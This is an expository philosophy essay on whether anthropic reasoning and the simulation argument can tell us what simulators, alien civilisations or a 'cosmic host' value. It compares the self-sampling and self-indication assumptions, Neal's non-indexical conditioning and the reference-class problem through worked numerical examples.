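# Can anthropic and simulation reasoning tell us what other agents value?

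## The question and the reasoning it depends on

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a certain situation. Philosophers and cosmologists use it to ask how large the universe is, how long humanity will last and whether our world is a computer simulation. Many of these arguments involve other agents: distant civilisations, inhabitants of other universes, or simulators, who run computer simulations containing conscious observers. Some writers also ask what those agents value. It is an open question whether arguments that other agents probably exist can also support a definite change of belief about what they want.

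The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes that further step in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the scale of the whole cosmos, and then guesses at what it values. He suggests that the host may want humans to build superintelligence and may dislike delays that make it more likely that they never will. It may also care less about a new AI's exact goals than about how cooperative the AI is. Bostrom hedges all of these claims and labels the manuscript a draft.

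Bostrom gives several arguments that the host exists, any one of which would be enough. If we live in a simulation, at least one simulator exists. If the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, and it is infinite if it is flat or open and has the simplest overall shape. A finite universe might still be big enough to make some likely, though he doubts that the part we can observe is. Some theories of cosmic inflation imply a vast number of other universes, and string theory seems to allow them. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics adds further branches of reality, though Bostrom finds it unclear how much the low-weight branches should count. Some religions posit a deity or deities. Humans might also build a superintelligence that later joins or becomes the host.

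The case that other powerful agents exist is fairly strong because so many arguments lead to it that several could fail without overturning the conclusion. But this variety makes it harder to work out what the agents value. A deity, a simulator and a civilisation beyond the reach of our telescopes may have nothing in common except great power, so a guess about the values of one may not apply to the others.

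### The simulation argument

The first route relies on an argument that Bostrom built around a short formula in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it could run the simulation using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. A technologically mature civilisation could therefore run enormous numbers of these "ancestor-simulations" if it wished.

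Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to technological maturity. Let i be the fraction of mature civilisations with an interest in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The share of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then:

p × i × N / (p × i × N + 1)

If p and i are each one in a hundred and N is a million, their product is 100 and the simulated share is 100/101, or about 99%. With N that large, the share stays low only if p or i is very close to zero. So at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours reach maturity, almost no mature civilisations run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Bostrom adds that in the third case each of us should be almost certain of living in a simulation, since we know of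 nothing in our experience that makes us more likely than others to be exceptions.

The formula uses averages, which can mislead, as Carlsmith (2022) shows in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. Suppose one civilisation has ten early inhabitants and later runs a thousand simulations of ten people each, while another has a billion early inhabitants and runs none. The formula gives 500/501 as the share of people who are simulated, but the true share is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki have proposed patches. The example also matters for values, because it shows that the answer can depend on whether the wish to simulate is correlated with some other trait, in this case population.

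Bostrom's argument does not show which of the three possibilities is true. In 2003 he thought it sensible to split one's confidence roughly evenly among them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure.

We learn even less from the simulation argument about what simulators value. The fraction i includes every civilisation interested in running ancestor-simulations, whatever its reasons, so a historian, a game designer and a sadist all enter the formula in the same way. The second possibility does give us some information about motives. It holds only if nearly every mature civilisation either has no wish to run ancestor-simulations or prevents its members from running them, which is why Bostrom says it would require a strong convergence among advanced societies. Under the third possibility, the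 one with simulators, we learn only that somebody was able and willing to run this simulation.

Bostrom accepts this limit. He writes in the FAQ that the simulation hypothesis implies neither that a benevolent deity exists nor that none does, and he sees no clear way to estimate whether simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about why anyone would run simulations. He does give "a little bit of credibility" to the idea that simulators reward good behaviour by familiar moral standards, because they might descend from earlier humans who recognised those standards. That support rests on an assumption about ancestry, and the three-part conclusion does not depend on it.

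### Locating oneself and learning from evidence

Moving from "most people like us live in simulations" to "we probably do" requires a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world as a whole is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the idea with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had known all along that some shopper was making a mess, but he stopped walking and rearranged his cart only once he believed that he himself was doing it. Similarly, someone could have a complete map of the world and still not know where they are on it.

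Carlsmith gives a case closer to simulation. Someone wakes in a white room with the number 3 written on one hand. A sign explains that God made nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, put them all in identical rooms, and gave each a number drawn from a hat. If the sign is true, the person in the room should be 90% confident of being simulated. The 3 doesn't change this, because each simulated person was as likely to draw it as the unsimulated one. So the occupant has a precise and well-founded belief about whether they are simulated, but almost no idea why anyone would fill nine rooms with simulated people.

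Evidence can do more than the 3 did, and Bayesian updating is the standard account of how much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as a procedure for degrees of belief, or credences, in which one sets the credence in every possibility ruled out by the new evidence to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. The credences one had before the evidence are called the prior.

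Suppose our simulator is either a historian who reproduces ordinary lives or an entertainer who wants drama, and the two seem equally likely. Of 100 equally probable cases, 50 then have a historian and 50 have an entertainer. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an uneventful life occurs in 30 of the historian cases and 10 of the entertainer cases. Someone whose life is uneventful can rule out the other 60 cases. Of the 40 that remain, 30 have a historian, so their credence in the historian rises from 50% to 75%. Someone who started at 10% would rise to 25% on the same evidence. If uneventful lives were equally common in both kinds of case, neither person's credence would change.

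This procedure has some difficulty with self-locating beliefs. Someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon must give up that certainty half an hour later, but the Bayesian rule never revises a certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now broadly agree that the rule needs amending or supplementing for such beliefs, but not on how. Anthropic reasoning similarly needs a rule that connects the number of observers in a hypothesis to one's confidence in it. The two main candidates, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), often give different results.

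### Whose values?

"What do other agents value?" can mean at least three things: what whoever simulates us values, if anyone does; what values are typical across all civilisations; or which values have the most power behind them. Each question needs its own value distribution, meaning the share of agents, under a stated weighting, that hold each set of values. An invented population of 100 mature civilisations shows how much the answers can differ.

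| Kind of civilisation | Number | Simulations per civilisation | Units of resources per civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardeners, who tend their own planet | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Historians, who study the past | 9 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expanders, who take what they can reach | 1 | 1,000 | 891 |

Gardeners make up 90% of civilisations, but they simulate no one. If every simulation holds the same number of people, historians simulate 90% of all simulated people. The single expander controls 90% of all resources. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and anyone who switches between them without saying so will make a large mistake.

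This mistake is easy to make with the cosmic host. Bostrom defines the host by its dominance, which is a matter of power. The simulation argument supports, at most, the existence of our own simulators, who need not be dominant. As Bostrom pointed out in 2003, they may themselves live in a simulation and be subject to the power of whoever runs it. The argument from a very large universe supports the existence of civilisations in general, dominant or not.

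Bostrom addresses part of this in an appendix. He finds only "very shaky" ground for thinking that the host's existing members would have little reason to object to a superintelligence we built. The argument is that if humanlike civilisations built those members, ours would be one more draw from the same distribution of goals. But some hosts may have no humanlike ancestry, and a host's norms may give more weight to members with more resources or power. Some values also refer to their owner. If every existing superintelligence wants high reward for itself, a new one that also wants high reward for itself does the others little good, even though its goal is worded identically.

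### Expectations, updates and the three inputs

A person can have a view about alien values without having learned anything about them. Someone might think from the start that 75% of advanced civilisations favour cooperation, because cooperation is beneficial, and still think so after working through every published simulation argument. That person has an expectation but has not made an update, which is a change in credence that evidence or an anthropic rule produces.

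Bostrom's guess that the host wants us to build superintelligence is mostly an expectation in this sense. Bostrom argues that hosts with a very wide range of values would want a superintelligence aligned with them. This argument is about what agents with goals find useful, and one could make it without knowing whether any such agents exist. It may well be sound, but our existence and our position in the world add no support to it, and we can learn little from it about which of those many values the host has.

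According to Carlsmith, anthropic rules identify a further kind of evidence that people often overlook. For SIA, this evidence is the fact that we exist, and for SSA, it is the fact that we exist as these particular people and not as others. If either fact is more probable under some hypotheses about values than under others, it can change credences about values as any other evidence would.

A case from cosmology illustrates how this could work. Bostrom (2002) points out in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that in a large enough universe, someone somewhere makes every possible human observation, even if only a brain that formed by chance in the radiation from a black hole. Imagine two theories about the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, one on which its temperature is about 2.7 kelvin, the measured value, and another on which it is 3.1. Both make it practically certain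 that somebody measures 2.7, so the fact that somebody does cannot favour either. But the fact that we measure 2.7 can favour the first theory, provided we reason as if we were randomly drawn from all observers, because nearly everyone who measures carefully gets 2.7 on the first theory and only a few deluded or very oddly placed observers do on the second. If the two theories seemed about equally likely before the measurement, the first is now much more likely.

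Values raise the same difficulty. The ensemble is the full set of worlds, civilisations or simulators that an argument treats as real or possible, and in a large and varied enough ensemble somebody holds almost any set of values one can describe. That such agents exist is then no news. Only their shares could be informative, and an inference about shares needs three inputs:

credence in a set of values, after the evidence ∝ starting probability × weight of observers × likelihood of our evidence

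(The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) The weight of observers depends on whom one counts and how much each counts. The likelihood is the share of those observers, given the values in question, who would see what we see. The starting probability is how likely one thought the values were before considering either of these, and Bayesian rules alone do not determine it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, after a hundred ravens, all black, one coherent prior makes the next raven more likely to be black and another makes it less likely.

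The table's nine historian civilisations and one expander show how much the answer depends on each input. Assumptions about how many simulated people see a world like ours matter, and here the share is one in five for the historians and four in five for the expander. If each civilisation runs a thousand simulations with, for simplicity, one person in each, the historians simulate 1,800 people like us and the expander simulates 800. A simulated person like us should then be 69% confident that their simulator is a historian. That figure drops to 18% if the expander runs ten thousand simulations, and to below 3% if every civilisation runs one thousand but there are one historian and nine expanders. The evidence is the same in all three cases, and nobody has yet observed a civilisation of either kind from which to take the counts.

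## How the two sampling rules change beliefs about other agents' values

Counting simulators gives useful odds only if you already know what the world contains. Usually nobody does, and the possible worlds may contain very different numbers of people. SSA and SIA are two rules for reasoning in that situation.

SSA is the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from the actual observers in one's reference class, the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random draw. SIA is the rule that one should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's situation they contain. Let w be a possible world and E all of one's present evidence, including memories. Let n(E) be the number of observers in w who have that evidence, and N(R) the number in w who belong to the reference class. Then:

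SSA: P(w | E) ∝ P(w) × n(E) / N(R)

SIA: P(w | E) ∝ P(w) × n(E)

SSA raises our credence in worlds where a larger share of the reference class has our evidence, and SIA raises it in worlds where more people have that evidence. These formulas are Carlsmith's, in slightly different notation, and his P(w) already includes ordinary scientific evidence. Under both rules, we then divide our credence in each world equally among the observers there who have our evidence. Carlsmith also counts observers moment by moment, so ten minutes of experience count ten times as much as one minute.

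The two rules sometimes give the same answer. In one of Carlsmith's cases, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. On tails, all ten get red. Under both rules, someone who wakes up in a red jacket should think tails is ten times as likely as heads, because tails puts ten times as many people in red jackets and the total number of people is the same.

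SIA and SSA give different probabilities when the possible outcomes contain different numbers of people. Suppose God flips a fair coin, creating one person in a red jacket on heads, and that person plus a million others in blue jackets on tails. In the dark, before anyone can see their jacket, SIA makes tails about a million times as likely as heads, while SSA keeps both at 50%. When the lights come on and a person sees that their jacket is red, SIA returns to 50% for each, since each outcome has exactly one red jacket. SSA, with everyone in the reference class, now makes heads about a million times as likely as tails. Most of the well-known objections to either rule are versions of this case.

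### The re-enactor and the abstainer

Suppose exactly one advanced civilisation ever exists. In world A, it simulates its own early history 1,000 times. In world B, it could do so but chooses not to. Each simulated population is the same size as the original, and nobody can tell which population they belong to. Each world has a prior probability of 1/2.

World A contains 1,001 populations with our evidence and world B contains one. SIA therefore gives A a credence of 1001/1002, or about 99.9%. Of the 1,001 populations in A, 1,000 live in simulations, so the chance of being simulated is 1000/1002.

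If SSA's reference class contains only people who share our evidence, n(E)/N(R) equals 1 in both worlds, and the probability of A stays at 1/2. The chance of being simulated is 1000/1001 if A is the real world, so the overall chance is half of that, about 0.4995. Someone using SSA with this class therefore learns nothing about whether the civilisation likes to re-enact its past, while someone with the same information who uses the other rule becomes almost certain that it does. A drawback of so narrow a class is that it also leaves the coin at 50% in the case of the ten jackets, where the red jacket plainly favours tails. With wider classes, SSA gives different answers about the civilisation.

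The SIA user learns only about values that affect the number of people like us. If the abstainers remember their history as one of plague and famine and refuse to put anyone through it again, while the re-enactors are curious and don't mind, SIA raises the odds of the callous civilisation over the compassionate one by a factor of 1,001. If instead the re-enactors regard every extra life as a gift and the abstainers don't care, SIA raises the odds of the generous civilisation by the same factor. Someone who initially gave a re-enacting civilisation a 30% chance of being generous and a 70% chance of being merely curious will still do so after the update.

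A kind civilisation may also create people who are nothing like us. Suppose it simulates a billion people in a paradise that none of them could mistake for our Earth. They add nothing to n(E), so SIA gives this civilisation no more weight than the abstainers. Simulated people add to n(E) only if their evidence matches ours, which includes experience of pain and war.

### The presumptuous philosopher

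Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In Carlsmith's telling, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. Scientists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them it is unnecessary, because the second theory is a trillion times likelier. The experiment then favours the first theory by a thousand to one, but she still thinks the second is a billion times likelier. She mortgages her house to bet on the next experiment, which also goes against her.

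The re-enactor case works the same way, but the hypotheses are about values instead of cosmology. Suppose ordinary evidence favoured abstention by 1,000 to 1, perhaps because our own society had banned such simulations and the ban looked permanent. With 1,000 re-enactments in world A, SIA would shift the odds to 1,001 to 1,000 in favour of the re-enactor, and with a million, to about 1,000 to 1.

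Values raise a further difficulty because we have no good upper limit on how many people a determined simulator would make. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 1/2 to a civilisation that runs a thousand re-enactments and one in a million to an obsessive one that runs a trillion. Under SIA, the obsessive civilisation becomes about 2,000 times more likely than the other. The answer depends almost entirely on how fast one's starting probabilities fall as the imagined simulators become more extreme, and few people have a considered view about that.

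Carlsmith calls the philosopher's confidence a very bad result but argues that we should consider accepting it. He first says that nobody should be certain of SIA. On a simple way of mixing the rules, someone 90% confident in SIA and 10% confident in SSA would be about 90% confident in the larger universe, instead of favoring it by a trillion to one. He also says the story is a little unfair to the philosopher, because if SIA is right, she has strong evidence for her theory and would almost never lose those bets. He concedes that neither point removes the discomfort.

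His main reply is that SSA leads to the same kind of overconfidence. Suppose we know that Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and two theories disagree only about how far the sphere extends. Everyone further out can tell they are not at the centre, so the number of people with our evidence is the same on both theories, and an SIA user does not shift toward either before the experiment. An SSA user who includes the outer observers in the reference class is almost sure that the sphere is small, because we make up a larger share of a smaller population. So the objection is not by itself a reason to prefer SSA, although someone could still take it as a reason to reject both.

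### Doomsday and the puppy

The case of the sphere resembles the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie popularized and credited to the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose humanity will either die out after about 200 billion people have lived or flourish until 200 trillion have. Carlsmith starts with 10% credence in early extinction and 90% in the long future. If the reference class is all humans, the first 200 billion people make up all of it under early extinction and a thousandth of it under the long future. For someone among those 200 billion, SSA therefore multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000, raising the credence in it from 10% to about 99%.

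SIA avoids this conclusion because two factors cancel, as Matthew Adelstein (2024) explains in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*. If the future has a thousand times as many people, one is a thousand times more likely to exist but, given that one exists, a thousandth as likely to be among the first 200 billion. The credence therefore stays at the level set by ordinary evidence about wars and pandemics.

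The argument can also apply to values. The short and long futures might differ only in what our descendants want. In the long future they choose to fill the galaxy, and in the short one they prefer to have few children and eventually none. Someone who accepts SSA could then infer from their own early birth date that our descendants will almost certainly not want to expand. The same reasoning makes the civilisation that simulates a billion people in paradise less probable, if those people are in the reference class. With a broad class, SSA lowers credence that there are agents who make many observers unlike us, whatever their reasons.

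SSA can also appear to give people influence over events that they do not affect. Carlsmith imagines someone in a red jacket, the only person in existence, who watches a boulder roll towards a puppy. Unless the boulder swerves, this person firmly intends to press a button that would create a trillion people in blue jackets. The person in red will be one observer among a trillion if the puppy dies but the only observer if it lives, so under SSA they should expect the boulder to swerve. Carlsmith adds that access to the button would be worth paying for under evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had done.

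The same reasoning applies to distant and past events. Suppose the only other observers are a distant civilisation of a billion people, whose character was settled long ago. The person in red thinks there is a 1% chance that the civilisation is kind, and resolves to create the trillion people unless it turns out to be. If everyone is in the reference class, there are about a thousand times fewer observers if the civilisation is kind, so SSA raises the credence in kindness from 1% to about 91%, even though nobody has learned anything about the civilisation. It is hard to accept that a resolution about a button could be good evidence of a distant civilisation's character.

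Bostrom has defended SSA in a similar case, where Adam resolves to have a child, and through it billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past his cave. According to Adelstein, Bostrom accepts that Adam should expect the deer, denies that this involves any strange causation, and points out that sound probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. The astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests instead that Adam should doubt that he will ever be in a position to carry out the plan. Adelstein replies with the example of a device that will destroy the world only if a random number generator, choosing from 1 to 50, picks 47. If there are few other threats and a long future would contain vast numbers of people, the SSA user should expect 47. Ćirković's suggestion does little to avoid this result, because the generator picking 47 is the most likely way for the future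 to be short. Bostrom also hopes to avoid some of these results by narrowing the reference class.

SIA has a milder version of the problem. Suppose a machine will make a trillion copies of someone, each in a sealed white room, if and only if the boulder swerves. Before entering such a room, an SIA user expects the puppy to die. Once inside, the same person should be confident that it lived, because nearly everyone who might be having that experience exists only if the boulder swerved. If the boulder did not swerve, the single person in a room is wrong, and could have predicted the mistake. Carlsmith thinks this is less bad than the SSA result, because an SIA user does not expect the machine to save the puppy and so has no reason to seek it out.

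### Neal's alternative

Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects both rules as ad hoc. He instead takes everything an observer remembers and asks how likely it is, under each hypothesis, that *somebody* has exactly those memories. The method is "non-indexical" because it ignores the fact that the memories are the observer's own.

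Neal introduces the method with a person who volunteers for an experiment and thinks that every number of subjects from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each subject flips a coin three times, and she gets heads, tails, tails. If she considers only that some subject got that sequence, her probabilities run from 0.9% for one subject to 6.9% for twenty. Neal thinks this is wrong, because she was bound to get some sequence and it should not matter which. He thinks the fact that she was chosen at all should favour large numbers more strongly, giving 0.5% for one subject and 9.5% for twenty.

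The full set of her memories gives the second pair of figures. One person in eight gets heads, tails, tails, so in a group of twenty somebody very probably does, and adding more people makes little difference. A lifetime of memories is vastly rarer. If each person has a tiny chance ε of having them, the chance that at least one of N people does is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ N × ε

as long as N × ε is small. Twice as many people make it twice as likely that somebody has those memories. This is why Neal's method usually gives the same answers as SIA, without a reference class and without treating one's own existence as a special kind of evidence.

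Neal's method and SIA can give different results when simulators are involved. Suppose each of the re-enactor's simulations produces people with somewhat different lives. World A then has 1,001 chances to produce someone with exactly our memories, while world B has one, and Neal's method gives A the same 99.9% as SIA. But if every re-enactment is an exact copy, the copies include such a person only if the original population does, so they don't make such a person more likely to exist, and Neal's method leaves A at 1/2. A simulator's preference for variety therefore affects the result under Neal's method but not under SIA.

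Neal recommends his method only for universes that are unlikely to contain two people with exactly the same memories. Carlsmith regards this restriction as a serious weakness. If the people in red jackets are exact copies of one another, the method cannot favour the outcome with ten of them over the outcome with one. In a universe so large that every possible set of memories belongs to somebody, it cannot favour theories on which our observations are common over theories on which they are rare.

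In the presumptuous philosopher's case, Neal thinks SIA gives the correct answer if the theories agree on the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it, but that no clear conclusion follows if they differ on size. Re-enactments add people to a universe without enlarging it, so on his view the preference for the re-enactor is easier to defend than the philosopher's preference for a larger universe, at least if the re-enactments vary.

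### From our existence to a good creator

Adelstein and Amos Wollen have used SIA to argue for a conclusion about values: that a perfectly good creator exists. In *We Finally Published the Paper on the Anthropic Argument For God's Existence*, a post on his blog Bentham's Bulldog, Adelstein sets out the argument in four steps:

1. SIA is correct.
2. If it is, the number of people is a very large infinity.
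3. So many people are far more likely to exist if God exists than if God does not.
4. So their number is strong evidence that God exists.

The second step extends SIA to infinite populations. Adelstein reasons that if ten times as many people make one's existence ten times likelier, then infinitely many more make it infinitely likelier. Some infinities are larger than others, so one should believe in the largest number of people there could be. The third step depends on the claim that it is good to create someone and give them a good life, so a good being of unlimited power would have no reason to stop after one universe or a hundred. He thinks physics without God is less able to account for so many people, because even the endless universes of inflationary cosmology would contain only the smallest infinity of them.

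The published paper is more cautious than the blog post. It does not defend SIA, but concludes that anyone who accepts SIA should take seriously one of three views: theism, modal realism (every possible world is as real as ours), or axiarchism (some impersonal force makes good things happen). Of these, only theism involves an agent with values.

Many people will take the conclusion as a reason to doubt the first step. In the presumptuous philosopher case, scientists propose the theories, but Adelstein writes in another post, *Eneasz Brodski Makes Silly Mistakes*, that "No physics is needed!" to establish an infinite population. He and Wollen originally called their paper *A Presumptuous Proof of Theism*. Even someone who accepts SIA might hesitate at the second step, since Carlsmith, who defends the rule, says that it has trouble with infinities.

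Some rivals to theism also predict a vast number of people, but without a creator. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, appeals to the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every possible mathematical object exists, including those that contain conscious observers. In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* (2025), Adelstein agrees that this would produce as many people as there could be. He objects that it would also produce endless worlds that match ours until now and turn to jelly a second later, which would leave us no reason to trust that the sun will rise. Alexander answers that any theory with infinitely many observers needs a measure, a rule that assigns them relative weights, before it can yield probabilities, which would mean that theism needs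 one too.

Walker (2009), in *The anthropic argument against the existence of God*, argues that a morally perfect God would have created other perfect beings instead of humans, so our existence is evidence against God. This directly challenges the third step, because under SIA, observers who could not be us do not count in a hypothesis's favor. A defender can answer that a God with unlimited power could create both perfect beings and humans, but must then explain why a good God would do so. The historian Richard Carrier (2025) objects that a God who wanted as many people as possible would have filled every planet and the space between them with people, which we do not observe. Adelstein's version puts the people in other universes, which makes the emptiness of ours less surprising but removes the most obvious way to test the claim.

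The third step poses a particular problem for some believers. A common response to terrible suffering is that humans are in no position to judge what God would do. Anyone who gives that response cannot also be confident that God would create as many people as possible.

Suppose, however, that SIA is correct and a good creator would make very many people like us. Assign a 1% chance to a good creator, 1% to a creator who makes people just to collect them, and 98% to a world with no creator. To keep the arithmetic finite, suppose either creator would make a million times as many people like us as the world with no creator contains. SIA then raises the credence in the good creator from 1% to almost 50%, which is a large change in belief about values, but it raises the credence in the collector by the same amount. If the collector had started at 10% and the good creator still at 1%, the good creator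 would end at about 9%. Making both creators a trillion times more prolific would not raise that figure above one in eleven.

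## Who counts as an observer like oneself

SSA doesn't specify who belongs to the reference class, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. The choice of reference class can determine what we believe about other agents' values.

### The re-enactor's descendants

In the earlier example of the re-enactor and the abstainer, world A has 1,001 populations with our evidence and world B has one. If the reference class contains only those people, the probability of A stays at 1/2. Now suppose the civilisation also has later members, who know that they live after technological maturity and so cannot be us. We can count these later members in units, each equal in size to the original early population.

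If each world has 9,000 such units and we include them in the class, people with our evidence make up 1,001 of 10,001 units in world A, or about 10%, and one of 9,001 in world B, or about 0.01%. Our evidence is about 900 times more common in A, so the probability of A rises to about 0.999. But if the re-enactor also wants many descendants, and world A has 9,000,000 later units while B still has 9,000, people with our evidence make up about 0.01% of the class in both worlds, and the probability of A falls back to about 0.50.

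| Later units in world A | Later units in world B | SSA's probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| None in the class | None in the class | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.999 |
| 9,000,000 | 9,000 | 0.50 |
| 9,000,000,000 | 9,000 | 0.001 |

SIA gives 0.999 in every row because none of the later people have our evidence. SSA leaves the probability at 0.50 in every row if we exclude the later people. If we include them, the result depends on whether civilisations that like to re-enact their past also tend to have many descendants, and nobody has data on that.

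### Who might belong

Later people are hard to classify even in ordinary cosmology. *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?* asks whether future generations count as separate observers, given that we could pass our measurements on to them, and whether the ancient Egyptians do. It argues that choosing a class of observers amounts to choosing weights for possible universes, and that the expected strength of the cosmological constant, which governs how fast space expands, depends enormously on those weights.

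In the re-enactor case, counting AI systems as observers or not could by itself change how likely it seems that a civilisation likes to re-enact its past. Suppose 9,000 of the re-enactor's 9,000,000 later units are human and the rest are AI systems, while the abstainer's 9,000 are all human. Someone who counts AI systems as observers ends at a probability of 0.50, and someone who doesn't ends at 0.999.

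Adding aliens to both worlds can undo the effect of the AI systems. If each world also contains a billion units of aliens, living somewhere the civilisation never reaches, they outnumber everyone else. The re-enactor's extra descendants then hardly change the total, and the probability of A returns to 0.999 even with the AI systems in the class. A large enough population of bystanders makes SSA give nearly the same answer as SIA, whatever the bystanders want.

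Most people would include simulated people who have our evidence, since any of us might be one. Someone who thinks computers cannot be conscious might leave them out, and world A would then have only one population with our evidence. With 9,000 later units in each world, the probability of A would stay at 1/2, and the wish to re-enact would not affect our beliefs.

Under SSA, including simulators in the reference class favours small groups of simulators. Suppose exactly one simulated population exists, and it is ours. Either a single hobbyist runs it, or a society a thousand times our size voted to run it. Including the simulators multiplies the odds of the hobbyist over the society by about 1,000. We would then expect our world to reflect one person's private tastes instead of a society's shared norms, purely because societies have more members.

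### The widest class

One response is to include every observer in the reference class. This avoids choosing among observers but still requires a line between observers and everything else. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, doubts that there is such a line, and asks whether a short computer program that prints one of its own variables, a particle detector, or two mirrors facing each other would count as observers. Including every observer also leads to the result in the last section, where a resolution about a button becomes evidence that a distant civilisation is kind.

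Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the exact boundary of the reference class doesn't matter as long as the class is large enough for the question. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and has no idea how many people live there or in the United States. The chance that somebody exactly like Alice exists is proportional to the number of Welsh people, and the chance of picking her at random from both countries is one divided by their combined population. Multiplying these gives a probability proportional to the Welsh share of the combined population. If Alice began by thinking every share equally likely, her credence that Wales has more people rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

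Suppose she now widens the class to everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. This multiplies the earlier result by the share of the wider population that lives in Wales or the United States. If that share does not depend on how Wales compares with the United States, her conclusion about the two countries does not change.

With values, the further fraction often does matter. In the AI case, everyone in the abstainer's world is human, but only about one in 900 minds in the re-enactor's world is. Widening the class from humans to all minds therefore divides the odds on the re-enactor by 900, which cancels the whole shift. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that unknown quantities in such problems usually depend on one another. Their argument works for Alice because she can treat the rest of the world as a separate matter, but a civilisation's taste for re-enactment and its taste for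 building AI systems may well have a common cause.

### The narrowest class

The opposite response is to include only observers with exactly one's own evidence. Bostrom calls this the minimal reference class in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his 2002 book on anthropic reasoning. It excludes descendants, aliens and simulators, so the re-enactor's probability stays at 1/2 whatever their number.

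Bostrom rejects the minimal reference class because it makes too much evidence worthless. In one of his examples, three rooms hold one person each. On one theory, two of the people have black beards and one has a white beard, while on the other, one has a black beard and two have white beards. Someone who finds that he has a black beard should surely favour the first theory, by two to one if he initially thought the theories equally likely. With the minimal class he stays at 50%, because everyone in his class has a black beard on either theory.

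The same numbers apply to a simulator who runs three worlds and makes two of them harsh if callous, but only one if kinder. People in a harsh world who use the minimal class learn nothing about which kind of simulator they have. This is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to learn about simulators' values from what our world is like.

Anthony DiGiovanni has some sympathy for the minimal class but does not fully endorse it. His note *Is God's coin toss with equal numbers a counterexample to mrcSSA?* returns to the case of the ten jackets, where the minimal class seems to give the wrong answer. At first he thought that people who use the minimal class would favour tails like everyone else. He then realised that a defender of it would describe the evidence differently, as the fact that *someone* in a white room has a red jacket. That fact is certain whether the coin lands heads or tails,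 so it favours neither.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what "I" refers to. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) describes two views. On the first, I am a particular person, and given that this person exists, there was no chance of my being anyone else. On the second, I am a first-person perspective that could equally have been any observer's. The minimal class fits the first view, and the widest class fits the second. DiGiovanni finds some merit in the first view but does not think we have to accept it.

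Other people prefer the minimal class because of the decisions it leads to. Tristan Cook's *Anthropics* ranks it above SIA and above SSA with larger classes, because someone who combines it with evidential decision theory makes the choices they would have wanted beforehand. Suppose everyone with our evidence must decide whether to bet on world A, will decide alike, and cares about total winnings. If A is real, 1,001 populations win, so it would have made sense beforehand to accept odds of up to 1,001 to 1. Someone who uses SIA also considers A 1,001 times likelier, so they would accept odds of about a million to one, because they count the same populations in both the belief and the payoff.

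DiGiovanni replies that beliefs about the world should not depend on one's decision theory, or on whether one cares about other people's winnings. He also cites a case by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer in which someone who uses the minimal class accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose money. His first reply seems right where values are concerned, because whether a civilisation re-enacted its past does not depend on whether I am selfish or generous.

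### Letting the class vary

Bostrom looks for a class between the two extremes and lets it depend on who is reasoning and when. In his main example, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads, it makes one person with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails, it makes only the one with the black beard. They spend an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. If the class includes every hour of everyone's life, someone knows they have a black beard in one hour out of four on heads and one out of two on tails, so a person who sees that their beard is black lowers their credence in heads to 1/3.

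Bostrom thinks the person with the black beard may instead put his hour with the lights on in a separate reference class, because he now knows his beard's colour and that changes his situation in a way that matters to the question. His credence in heads then stays at 1/2. By the same reasoning, someone could exclude later people from the reference class in the re-enactor case because they know how their civilisation turned out.

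Bostrom argues only that a reference class must be wider than the minimal one for cosmology to be possible, and narrower than the universal one to avoid the strangest results. He suspects that the choice within those limits will always be partly subjective, like the choice of prior probabilities. If so, two reasonable people with the same evidence could assign the re-enactor probabilities of 0.50 and 0.999.

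Neal objects to comparing the choice of a reference class to the choice of a prior. A prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas he thinks a choice of class reflects, if anything, an ethical judgement. His objection is especially strong here, because someone who includes AI systems in the class out of moral respect should not, for that reason, become less confident that a distant civilisation re-enacts its past.

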